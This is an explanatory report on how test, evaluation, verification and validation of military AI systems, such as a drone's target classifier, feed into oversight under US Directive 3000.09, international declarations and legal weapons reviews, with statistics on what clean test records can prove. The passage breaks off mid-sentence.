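# Verification and validation as a basis for overseeing military AI systems

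## What do test, evaluation, verification and validation mean?

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) covers the activities that produce evidence about whether a system works and is fit for use. Armed forces did this work long before they bought any artificial intelligence (AI). The US Air Force founded its Test Center in 1951, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested. Governments now want to apply TEVV to AI, on the reasoning that if a system has passed rigorous TEVV, the people responsible for it will know what it can do and can keep control of it.

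Military AI systems fall roughly into four groups. Target-recognition software picks out vehicles, ships or people in images and radar returns. Autonomous vehicles and weapons move, and in some cases attack, without continuous human control; *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, cites reports of drones in Ukraine that use basic autonomy for guidance. Decision aids sort information and suggest actions. Language-model assistants draft, summarise and rank in ordinary language. In practice the groups overlap. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran.

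An image classifier on a surveillance drone is a much simpler system that still presents most of the same difficulties. The drone films an area, and for each frame the classifier outputs a label (armoured vehicle, lorry, nothing of interest) and a score. When the score for "armoured vehicle" passes a threshold, an analyst on the ground gets an alert, looks at the picture and decides whether to tell the commander.

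This drone may well fly a fixed pattern of waypoints by itself, which is autonomy but needs little or no AI. The classifier is AI, but it has no autonomy because it only puts an alert on a screen. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as people delegating a task to a machine, and AI as one means of getting the task done. It describes a person as "in the loop" when the system needs human judgement to operate, as with the analyst; "on the loop" when the person only supervises and can shut the system down; and "out of the loop" when the system runs without human input or oversight. If engineers connected the classifier to the release of a missile, it would become part of an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons would apply to it.

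### The four words

Testing is measurement, and evaluation is the judgement people draw from it. For example, testers might fly a drone over forty vehicles in a car park and count the alerts its classifier raises. Concluding from that count that the classifier is good enough for a border patrol is evaluation. The conclusion goes beyond the test result because the border will look different from the car park.

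Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check against. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

Suppose the contract for the drone's classifier specifies how it must perform on an agreed set of daytime images of desert. The classifier must find at least 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles, at least 90 per cent of its alerts must be correct, and each answer must arrive within 200 milliseconds. The set contains 1,000 armoured vehicles. The classifier raises 980 alerts, all of them in time, and 920 are correct. It has found 92 per cent of the vehicles (testers call this figure recall) and 94 per cent of its alerts are correct (precision), so it passes verification.

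The army then sends the drone to a wooded border in winter, where the vehicles are hidden under nets and snow, and the classifier finds 70 out of 200. The system still meets its specification but fails validation, because its users needed to find hidden vehicles in a forest and nobody had written that requirement down. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for government test teams, warns that a system trained on unrepresentative data can look effective if the test data are unrealistic too.

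A system can also fail verification but pass validation. For example, a classifier might take 250 milliseconds when its specification allows 200, but an analyst would hardly notice the difference.

People also use "verification" and "validation" for things other than finished systems, which causes some confusion. In the Department of Defense guidebook on AI, verifying training data means establishing that its quality is high enough to train a credible model, and validating it means establishing that it suits the intended mission and environment. Testers verify and validate simulations as well. Calling something "validated" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was validated and for what use.

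Academic researchers sometimes use TEVV in a narrower sense than the military does. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six traditions and reserves the name for work with roots in software verification, which tries to put guarantees or bounds on a system's behaviour. Only about 8 per cent of the papers belonged to this tradition, against 57 per cent for benchmarking, where researchers compare systems by their scores on a standard set of tasks. Military TEVV includes everything from a laboratory score to a field exercise, and most of it does not provide guarantees.

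### Learned components

The drone's classifier, which tells tanks from lorries, is a learned component. This is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote.

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training starts with a collection of images that people have labelled. The training program feeds an image through the network, compares the network's output with the human label, and works out in which direction to nudge each parameter so that the error shrinks. It then nudges them all slightly and goes on to more images, over and over. If f(x; θ) is the output for image x with parameters θ, and y is the label that a person gave, training searches for parameters that make the average error over the n examples small:

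L(θ) = (1/n) Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Only the training images appear in that sum. If they all show desert, nothing in the procedure pushes the parameters towards values that work in snow. For this reason, the National Academies committee insisted that measurements made during training are valid for operations only if the data represent the conditions of use. For the same reason, it rated completeness, meaning whether the developers have sampled every kind of input, as the hardest property of a dataset to manage. Rare events are difficult to photograph, and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated.

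Testers also cannot read the finished classifier the way they would read a program's code. Image models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a single parameter generally has no clear meaning such as "has a turret".

Many AI systems contain no learned component. Expert systems and route planners that follow hand-written rules are AI by the usual definitions, and the Department of Defense guidebook treats them as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. Some learned components are trained without labelled examples. Engineers train some navigation and defensive weapon systems by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a sequence of choices and the training program scores the result at the end. Some components continue to learn while in use, but the drone's classifier is of the simpler, "frozen" kind, whose parameters don't change until the developer trains a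 new version.

Machine-learning engineers use the word validation in a sense that conflicts with the one above. They divide their data into portions used for different purposes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, distinguishes four such portions.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who works with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the parameters | Developers |
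| Validation | Checking progress during training and tuning its settings | Developers |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measuring performance on realistic data, including kinds of input absent from training | Testers, who withhold it from developers |

The validation set comes from the same population as the training set, which for the drone means more desert images. A good score on it is evidence that the network has not merely memorised its training images, but provides no evidence about how the network will perform in the forest. The score also tends to overstate the model's performance, since developers choose their settings to raise it. When a supplier reports that a model "performed well in validation", this may mean only that it scored well on such a set. Validation in the engineering sense requires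 something closer to the table's last row, followed by tests with a real drone and real analysts.

### Who does the testing

Developmental testing is done while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against requirements. The contractor does much of it, and government test teams do the rest. In the Air Force, the Test Center does the government's share. For the drone, testers would run the classifier on stored images, then mount it on the aircraft and fly it at different heights and in different light and weather until they knew where it began to fail. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this stage and must approve the test plan for some of the largest programmes.

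Operational testing comes later and judges whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires a system representative of what units will receive, trained operators, and realistic surroundings and threats. A unit of ordinary analysts would get the drone, an opposing force would hide its vehicles, and the testers would record whether the unit found them in time to matter. Federal law requires an organisation independent of the developer to run these tests, and each service has its own agency to do so, as AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations* sets out. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) sits above these agencies. It chooses which programmes to oversee, reviews their tests and reports on them independently to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

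Developmental testing roughly corresponds to verification, and operational testing to validation, although good developmental testers do some of both. The boundary between the two stages is less clear for AI, because developers keep revising the software and retraining the model after the point at which a missile design would have settled. The National Academies committee listed the lack of a clear boundary first among the differences between AI systems and ordinary weapons.

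### How testers came to see AI as a special problem

Systematic testing of image recognition began only in the early 1980s, after decades in which researchers had too few images and no agreed measures. Public competitions later became the standard method. The organisers publish labelled images, withhold the labels of a test set, and rank the entries by score. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2015 another network had reached 4.94 per cent, slightly below the 5.1 per cent that the National Academies report gives for humans. These were real advances, but a competition score compares classifiers on a fixed set of pictures and does not measure whether they meet a user's needs.

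In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, judged traditional testing poor at providing assurance about AI and concluded that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". It recommended that every military service make TEVV continuous, from specification through maintenance, and monitor how systems behave in use. Two years later, the National Academies committee endorsed that recommendation and found that the Air Force was still testing its AI by ad hoc methods, without formal guidance.

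The committee thought less had to change. In its view, the engineering principles behind seventy-five years of aircraft testing still applied, and the difficulties came from particular features of AI: behaviour that is statistical rather than fixed, dependence on data, models that change after fielding, and attacks aimed at the model itself. This seems the better account, because the drone's learned component needs a new type of testing, but rule-based AI and the airframe do not.

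Formal guidance followed in the December 2024 manual on operational testing and the two 2025 guidebooks. The Department of Defense manual mainly covers supervised learning, the method used to train the drone's classifier, and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Little more than a year after the manual took effect, Central Command was using a language model, a form of generative AI, to rank targets.

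### Who oversees

Oversight of a military system is the power to see what the system does, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop it if not. Several people and bodies have some of this power, some of them much closer to the machine than others.

The operator, here the drone's analyst, is closest to the system and can compare the label with the picture, ignore the alert, or switch the classifier off if the engineers built a switch. The Pentagon's AI principles include this power to disengage a system under the heading "governable". The commander decides whether to fly the drone over this forest this week, and so needs to know in which conditions it has worked before. An approving official decides whether the force should buy and field the system at all, and may never see it fly, so the official relies on a test report.

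A legislature is even further removed. It controls funding and legislation, and it can send auditors. For example, in October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI was short of staff, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

Other states have an interest too, since they may fight alongside the drone or against it. In 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for auditable methods and well-defined uses. By September 2025, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives no state the right to inspect another's test results.

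## How is this evidence supposed to support oversight?

Governments have been discussing rules for military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, ended with a Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* reports that 96 governments attended, including the United States and China, and that the document is not legally binding.

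Supporters of the Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), agree that humans remain responsible for what military AI does and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. They also agree that the people who work with such systems should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs. The Blueprint then lists possible measures, including "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols", verification, validation and accreditation (an official's decision that something is acceptable for a particular use), continuous monitoring, and "robust national oversight mechanisms". Its supporters commit only to discussing these measures further. The list includes both testing and oversight but does not explain how one helps the other.

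*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) connects testing to oversight. It reports on one of the summit's sessions, whose speakers came from American, British, Australian and Singaporean institutions. They started from two 2023 documents: the Political Declaration, which asks states to take measures for responsible AI throughout a system's life, and the first REAIM summit's Call to Action, which advocates testing and assurance before armed forces adopt AI. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army concluded that "developing rigorous TEVV frameworks will contribute to robust oversight mechanisms". Elsewhere in the report, the speakers went further and wrote that "T&E is how one ensures AI-enabled systems follow policy".

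Hepworth's version is modest, since hardly anyone would deny that test results are of some use to an overseer. The other version, that testing is how governments keep AI within their rules, depends on many more assumptions.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose the army arms the surveillance drone from the previous section with a missile, and the drone may fire only when the analyst has chosen the target. During trials, a test team finds that the classifier often mistakes snow-covered lorries for armoured vehicles. Four conditions must hold for this finding to prevent a lorry driver's death.

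1. The tests measure the properties that matter. Somebody had to think of putting snow-covered lorries in the trial, and had to count that mistake separately from harmless ones.
2. The results hold in use. The lorries at the border have to resemble the ones on the test range, and the drone has to carry the version of the classifier that the team tested.
3. The overseers receive the results and understand them. The commander at the border needs to hear about the lorries in words that make sense to someone planning a patrol.
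4. The overseers can refuse. The commander must be free to keep the drone on the ground when it snows, the approving official to withhold approval, and the legislature to withhold money.

The people in charge can base their decisions on what the testers found only if all four premises hold. An excellent trial is useless to a commander who never hears of it, and an official with full power to refuse will use it badly if all the results come from the desert and the system will be used elsewhere. Even small weaknesses add up. If each premise held nine times in ten, independently of the others, a finding would lead to a sound decision only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

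The premises can also hold for one overseer and fail for another. The analyst can refuse any attack but may never have seen the test report, and a minister may have the report but see none of the attacks. When a premise fails, testing can leave everyone worse off than no testing would, because a commander who would have been wary of an untested drone may trust one that has passed.

David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, saw fundamental gaps in the ability to predict how AI will perform in the real world, partly because most tests leave out the people who operate it. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, expected that forces would have to repeat their tests whenever the conditions of use change, perhaps quickly and in the theatre of war. He also thought that informed decisions depend on finding ways to communicate the results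 to decision-makers. According to the report, policymakers often have a poor understanding of testing. About a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, and the rest came from law, diplomacy, policy and similar fields. Mathematics was among the things the audience did not want to spend time on.

The speakers treated the first three premises as problems to work on and largely assumed the fourth, the power to refuse. Hepworth wanted strong governance "at every level", but nobody discussed who would stop a system after a bad result, or what would happen to a person who tried.

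### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has the most detailed public procedure for using test results to make decisions about weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but it imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons (Breaking Defense, 2023).

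The opening policy of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) presents testing as a basis for control. It requires weapons to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training, doctrine and tactics, these steps "will provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts; that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator; and that it will be robust enough to keep failures few and their consequences small.

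The directive sets no figure for "sufficient confidence". It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also says that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is a much weaker requirement than reducing it as far as possible. If a test shows that a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle once in every two hundred engagements, officials still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

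These testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, no matter how the Pentagon buys them. If a weapon contains AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data. When developers change the software after initial operational testing, testers must check that critical safety features have not degraded. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require more tests.

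The senior review, a separate and stricter procedure, applies to only some of these weapons, depending on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general, or all tanks of one model, do not. The table applies these rules to different versions of the drone.

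| Version of the drone | Category | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, and alerts an analyst | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed, and attacks only vehicles the analyst has picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Armed, and defends a staffed base against a sudden attack by enemy drones while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon used for defence | No |
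| Armed, and searches an area for any armoured vehicle to attack | Autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| The same hunting drone, approved for desert and now intended for snowy forest | Modified autonomous weapon | Yes, both times again, if the new conditions differ substantially from the approved ones |

The boundary between the categories is not always clear. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a group that a human selected.

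A weapon's category can also depend on its users' rules rather than on what the machine can do. The American company Anduril sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. According to the same article, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so forces operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review as long as nobody intends it to work in an autonomous mode. A commander who later wanted to use such a mode would need specific approval, unless another exemption covered that use.

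The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in drone strikes. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive's definitions would classify software that gathers information and proposes courses of action to commanders. The language model that ranked targets in the Iran campaign did roughly this kind of work. So the Pentagon's strictest review may miss AI that influences many attacks, if a human formally selects each target and a conventional weapon carries out the strike.

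### From test results to approval

For the hunting drone in the table, the Department of Defense's procedure begins before formal development, when the service asks for approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The finished weapon has no test results yet, so these officials review the design and the plans. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the service has a plan for testing under realistic conditions. The more serious the consequences of a mistaken attack would be, the more demanding the plan must be.

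Engineers then build the drone and testers try it out. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering evaluates the developmental testing. The operational test office approves the plans for operational tests of the largest programmes and any others it has chosen to oversee, and afterwards judges whether that testing was rigorous and realistic enough.

The service needs approval again before fielding the drone, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the one for research. The officials now have evidence to review. They must confirm that testers assessed the drone's performance, reliability and suitability under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. They must also confirm that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour, that operators can understand its controls, and that somebody will monitor it for changes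 in its surroundings, data and use. The directive again sets no pass mark, so the officials must check that the tests took place and covered the right subjects, then judge for themselves whether the results are good enough.

All three officials must approve, so each has a veto. This is the most concrete form of the fourth premise. The director of the test office has no vote, only a representative on the working group that supports the three. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the senior officials who would otherwise carry it out requests this. The testing rules still apply under a waiver, but it removes the step at which someone outside the service must examine the results and give approval. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers.

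Once the drone is in service, its test results are supposed to limit how commanders use it. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and approval. If the tests covered only desert, a patrol over snowy forest is outside the limits. Commanders therefore need to know what the tests covered. The Department of Defense relies on training and doctrine to convey this, and the services must review both periodically so that commanders understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations.

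Congress gets its evidence in a different way. For major programmes, title 10 of the US Code has long required the test office to report to the Secretary and the defence committees before full-rate production begins. The report must give the director's opinion on whether the operational tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. An unfavourable report does not stop the programme, but if the department goes ahead, it does so knowing that the committees have read the report.

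### The revision that President Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of it every year after that. No new version seems to have been publicly announced by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

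The memorandum also ordered standardised TEVV methods for national-security AI within 120 days, by October 3. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director were to review the methods, which would then be published "where appropriate".

The document reflects the same belief that testing supports control. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This is close to what this report means by oversight. One of its policies would help test results remain valid in use. Under that policy, no company should be able to make material changes to an AI system on which the forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not quietly replace the model that was tested.

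Other parts of the memorandum favor speed. The White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A winter trial that delays the drone by six months might produce the evidence a commander needs, or it might be an unnecessary barrier, and the memorandum contains no rule for deciding which. It lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability as the purposes of testing. It defines reliability as performing "as required", so the ability to distinguish a tank from a school bus is included only if somebody wrote it into the requirements.

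### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers also act as overseers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete review before fielding.

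RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (2025), noted that only a few countries can conduct such reviews and that the protocol does not define how to do them. The Blueprint's supporters only "encourage" the development of effective review procedures.

A lawyer can learn a good deal about most weapons from a description. The blast radius of a shell follows from its design, and a gunner decides where to aim it. But the hunting drone's classifier does part of the aiming, and nobody can tell from its design what it will identify as a tank. The law of war prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target, so the lawyer needs to know how often the drone would attack something else, and only tests can show that.

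The headline results may not be enough. In the previous section's example, 920 of the classifier's 980 alerts were correct, a precision of 94 per cent. Suppose that the test set also contained 6,000 civilian lorries and that all 60 wrong alerts came from them. The classifier then mistakes 1 lorry in 100 for an armoured vehicle. Now put it above a border road with 10 armoured vehicles and 2,000 lorries. It will raise about 9 correct alerts and 20 wrong ones:

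precision = 9 / (9 + 20) ≈ 31 per cent

The classifier is as good as before, but more than two-thirds of its alerts are now for civilian lorries. A lawyer who knew only the 94 per cent figure might approve the drone for a use in which most of its attacks would be mistakes. To judge legality "in some or all circumstances", lawyers need error rates for each kind of object and each set of conditions, and an estimate of what will be on the road.

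At the preliminary legal review, there are no test results from the finished weapon, so the lawyer can consider only its design and intended use. By the final review, the results are available, but the weapon has already been built and rejecting it is expensive. This is a good reason to have lawyers help plan the tests, so that the trials produce the figures they will need. The practice does not seem to be well established, since the audience of Helmer and colleagues listed how testing contributes to legal reviews among the things they had come to learn.

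### An attempt to put the procedure into law

A department can rewrite or waive its own directives. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the American procedure a firmer basis by writing it into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely followed a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of these weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

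The draft would have made the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would have required the operational test office to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also have prohibited using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

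For testers, the most useful part may be what the committee did with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that this was deliberate, since the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances, as Just Security recounts. That is a reasonable position for a policy, but it makes a poor specification because no test can show that a level of judgement is appropriate. The committee listed features that a weapon must have:

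- operators can supervise it;
- they can intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe allows them to take manual control;
- the weapon gives them adequate data for monitoring;
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A tester can check most of these. They can order the drone to break off an attack, time how long it takes, and repeat the test with the radio link jammed. But the list doesn't settle whether an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture is exercising judgement in any serious sense.

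The committee also wanted a repository of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help overseers check the premise that test results hold in use, which nobody can confirm from test data alone. If the drone had given 1 false alert per 100 lorries in trials but 5 per 100 at the border, an overseer could learn of the increase from the repository.

It is unclear whether any of this will become law. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. At that point, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version was still a committee bill. The following week, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill.

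The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the text drawn up for the House on December 8, has sections on the deputy directors of the operational test office, the availability of that office's annual reports, a test and evaluation repository with regional test hubs, and an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. But no section heading in the bill's titles on procurement and on research and testing mentions a review of autonomous weapons or a record of incidents. The Senate committee's framework may be elsewhere in the very long bill, so the headings do not prove that it was dropped.

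### Other states and the United Nations

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. At the Seoul summit, British and Australian specialists put more weight on what happens after approval than the American directive does. Boardman described TEVV as continuing for as long as a system is in use. Hepworth doubted that traditional military assurance, which prescribes the steps a programme must take, would suit AI that behaves unpredictably. He preferred to judge systems by whether they achieve the intended results within legal and ethical limits. His criticism applies fairly well to Directive 3000.09, which requires officials to confirm that testers have assessed a weapon but doesn't state what level the weapon must reach. Judging systems by outcomes has its own weakness, because somebody has to measure those outcomes in wartime, when it is often hard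 to establish what a missile hit.

Hepworth also suggested that states share data on AI performance to build confidence between their armed forces. Manoj Harjani, of RSIS, expected politics to be an obstacle, because states may argue less about the content of a testing standard than about who took part in writing it. In the report by Helmer and colleagues, he called complete consensus unrealistic and recommended working from the most widely accepted existing standards.

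The United Nations has been the main place for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, agreed to discuss them. A group of governmental experts followed, and in 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set the goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The talks did not meet that goal, partly because states could not agree on how to define an autonomous weapon, as Just Security explains.

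The treaty's parties had asked the group of experts to formulate elements of an international instrument and to report to their review conference in November 2026. The parties left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. If an instrument includes a duty to test, the negotiators will have to decide whether a state must give others any evidence of its testing.

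## How much can testing show?

The evidence that an approving official reads, or that one state might show another, usually starts with the number of trials testers ran and the number the system failed. Even a system that failed none of them may be much less reliable than it looks, and simple algebra shows how much less it could be.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers fly the armed drone past 30 civilian lorries, one at a time, and it never mistakes one for an armoured vehicle. Let p be the unknown probability of a mistake on any one pass. The chance of getting through n independent passes without a mistake is then

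(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 5 per cent, the drone would misidentify one lorry in 20 and still have a 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, chance of passing the trial.

To find out how bad the drone could be, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record becomes implausible. By convention they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The result is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For 30 passes without a mistake, it is about 9.5 per cent, so the trial can't rule out that the drone misidentifies one lorry in 11. One mistake in the 30 passes would raise the bound to about 15 per cent.

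| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | about 1 per cent |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| about 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The "95 per cent" means that if the drone's true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the drone is good enough.

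Live weapon tests often involve far fewer than 30 trials. One example is the AARGM-ER, a Northrop Grumman missile that homes in on enemy radars, though the sources do not describe it as an AI system. According to FlightGlobal, testers ran three trials in fiscal year 2025 against simulated air defences at China Lake in California, and only one succeeded. With one success in three, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the missile's success rate runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Under the plan, the first units would be able to use the missile early in fiscal year 2027, and the test office did not expect initial operational testing to start until after that.

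Three trials can still be very useful to engineers, who now have two malfunctions to investigate, but they are much less useful to an official who wants to know how often the missile works.

### Very low failure rates

Civil aviation has the best-known version of this problem, because its most critical systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for similar reliability. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

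In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question from the observer's side. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for t hours without failing, should put the chance that it runs for another s hours at

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. To justify much more confidence than this, an observer must have had strong grounds for it before the test began.

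One apparent way around these results is to repair every fault that testing uncovers and extrapolate from the improvement, but the improvement tends to slow as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system repaired in this way, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had grown less than fourfold while total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the common faults first and the rare ones later. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials starts again with each version. The Department of Defense (2025) lists rapid changes of configuration among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI.

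Another idea is redundancy, in which several programs vote on each decision. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, the majority vote should fail only about three times in a trillion. But this holds only if the programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one classifier misidentified a lorry under snow, two others probably would too, especially if their developers had trained all three on the same desert images.

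A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance. If a company's last five systems all met their reliability targets, and an official knows nothing else about the sixth, the same kind of calculation gives it a one-in-seven chance of missing its target.

Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept lower safety standards than airlines do, because a simpler and safer system may leave its users more exposed to the enemy. A surveillance classifier doesn't need an error rate as low as one in a billion hours. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for some uses, and the 2,995 error-free trials needed to support that rate are feasible for software that runs on stored images.

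Littlewood and Strigini thought that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Looking back in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

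The time needed for testing depends heavily on how often the system has to get something right. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing their one-in-a-billion requirement would take 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles one input a month, if each test lasts a tenth of a second. The drone's classifier, like the first system, handles ten inputs a second. That amounts to 360,000 frames in a ten-hour flight, so an error rate of 1 in 100,000 frames would still mean three or four errors per flight. Decisions to fire come up much less often, so a specification based on mistaken attacks per mission is easier to test than one that requires near-perfection on every frame, as long as testers can stage the attack decisions cheaply.

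### What the formula assumes

The 3/n rule treats every trial as a fresh, independent draw. Video breaks this assumption very easily. Suppose the drone makes 30 passes and films 100 frames on each. The testers have 3,000 frames, and if none contains an error they might report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But consecutive frames show the same lorry in the same light, so the classifier will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If the correlation between frames from one pass is 0.5, statisticians would count the 3,000 frames as roughly

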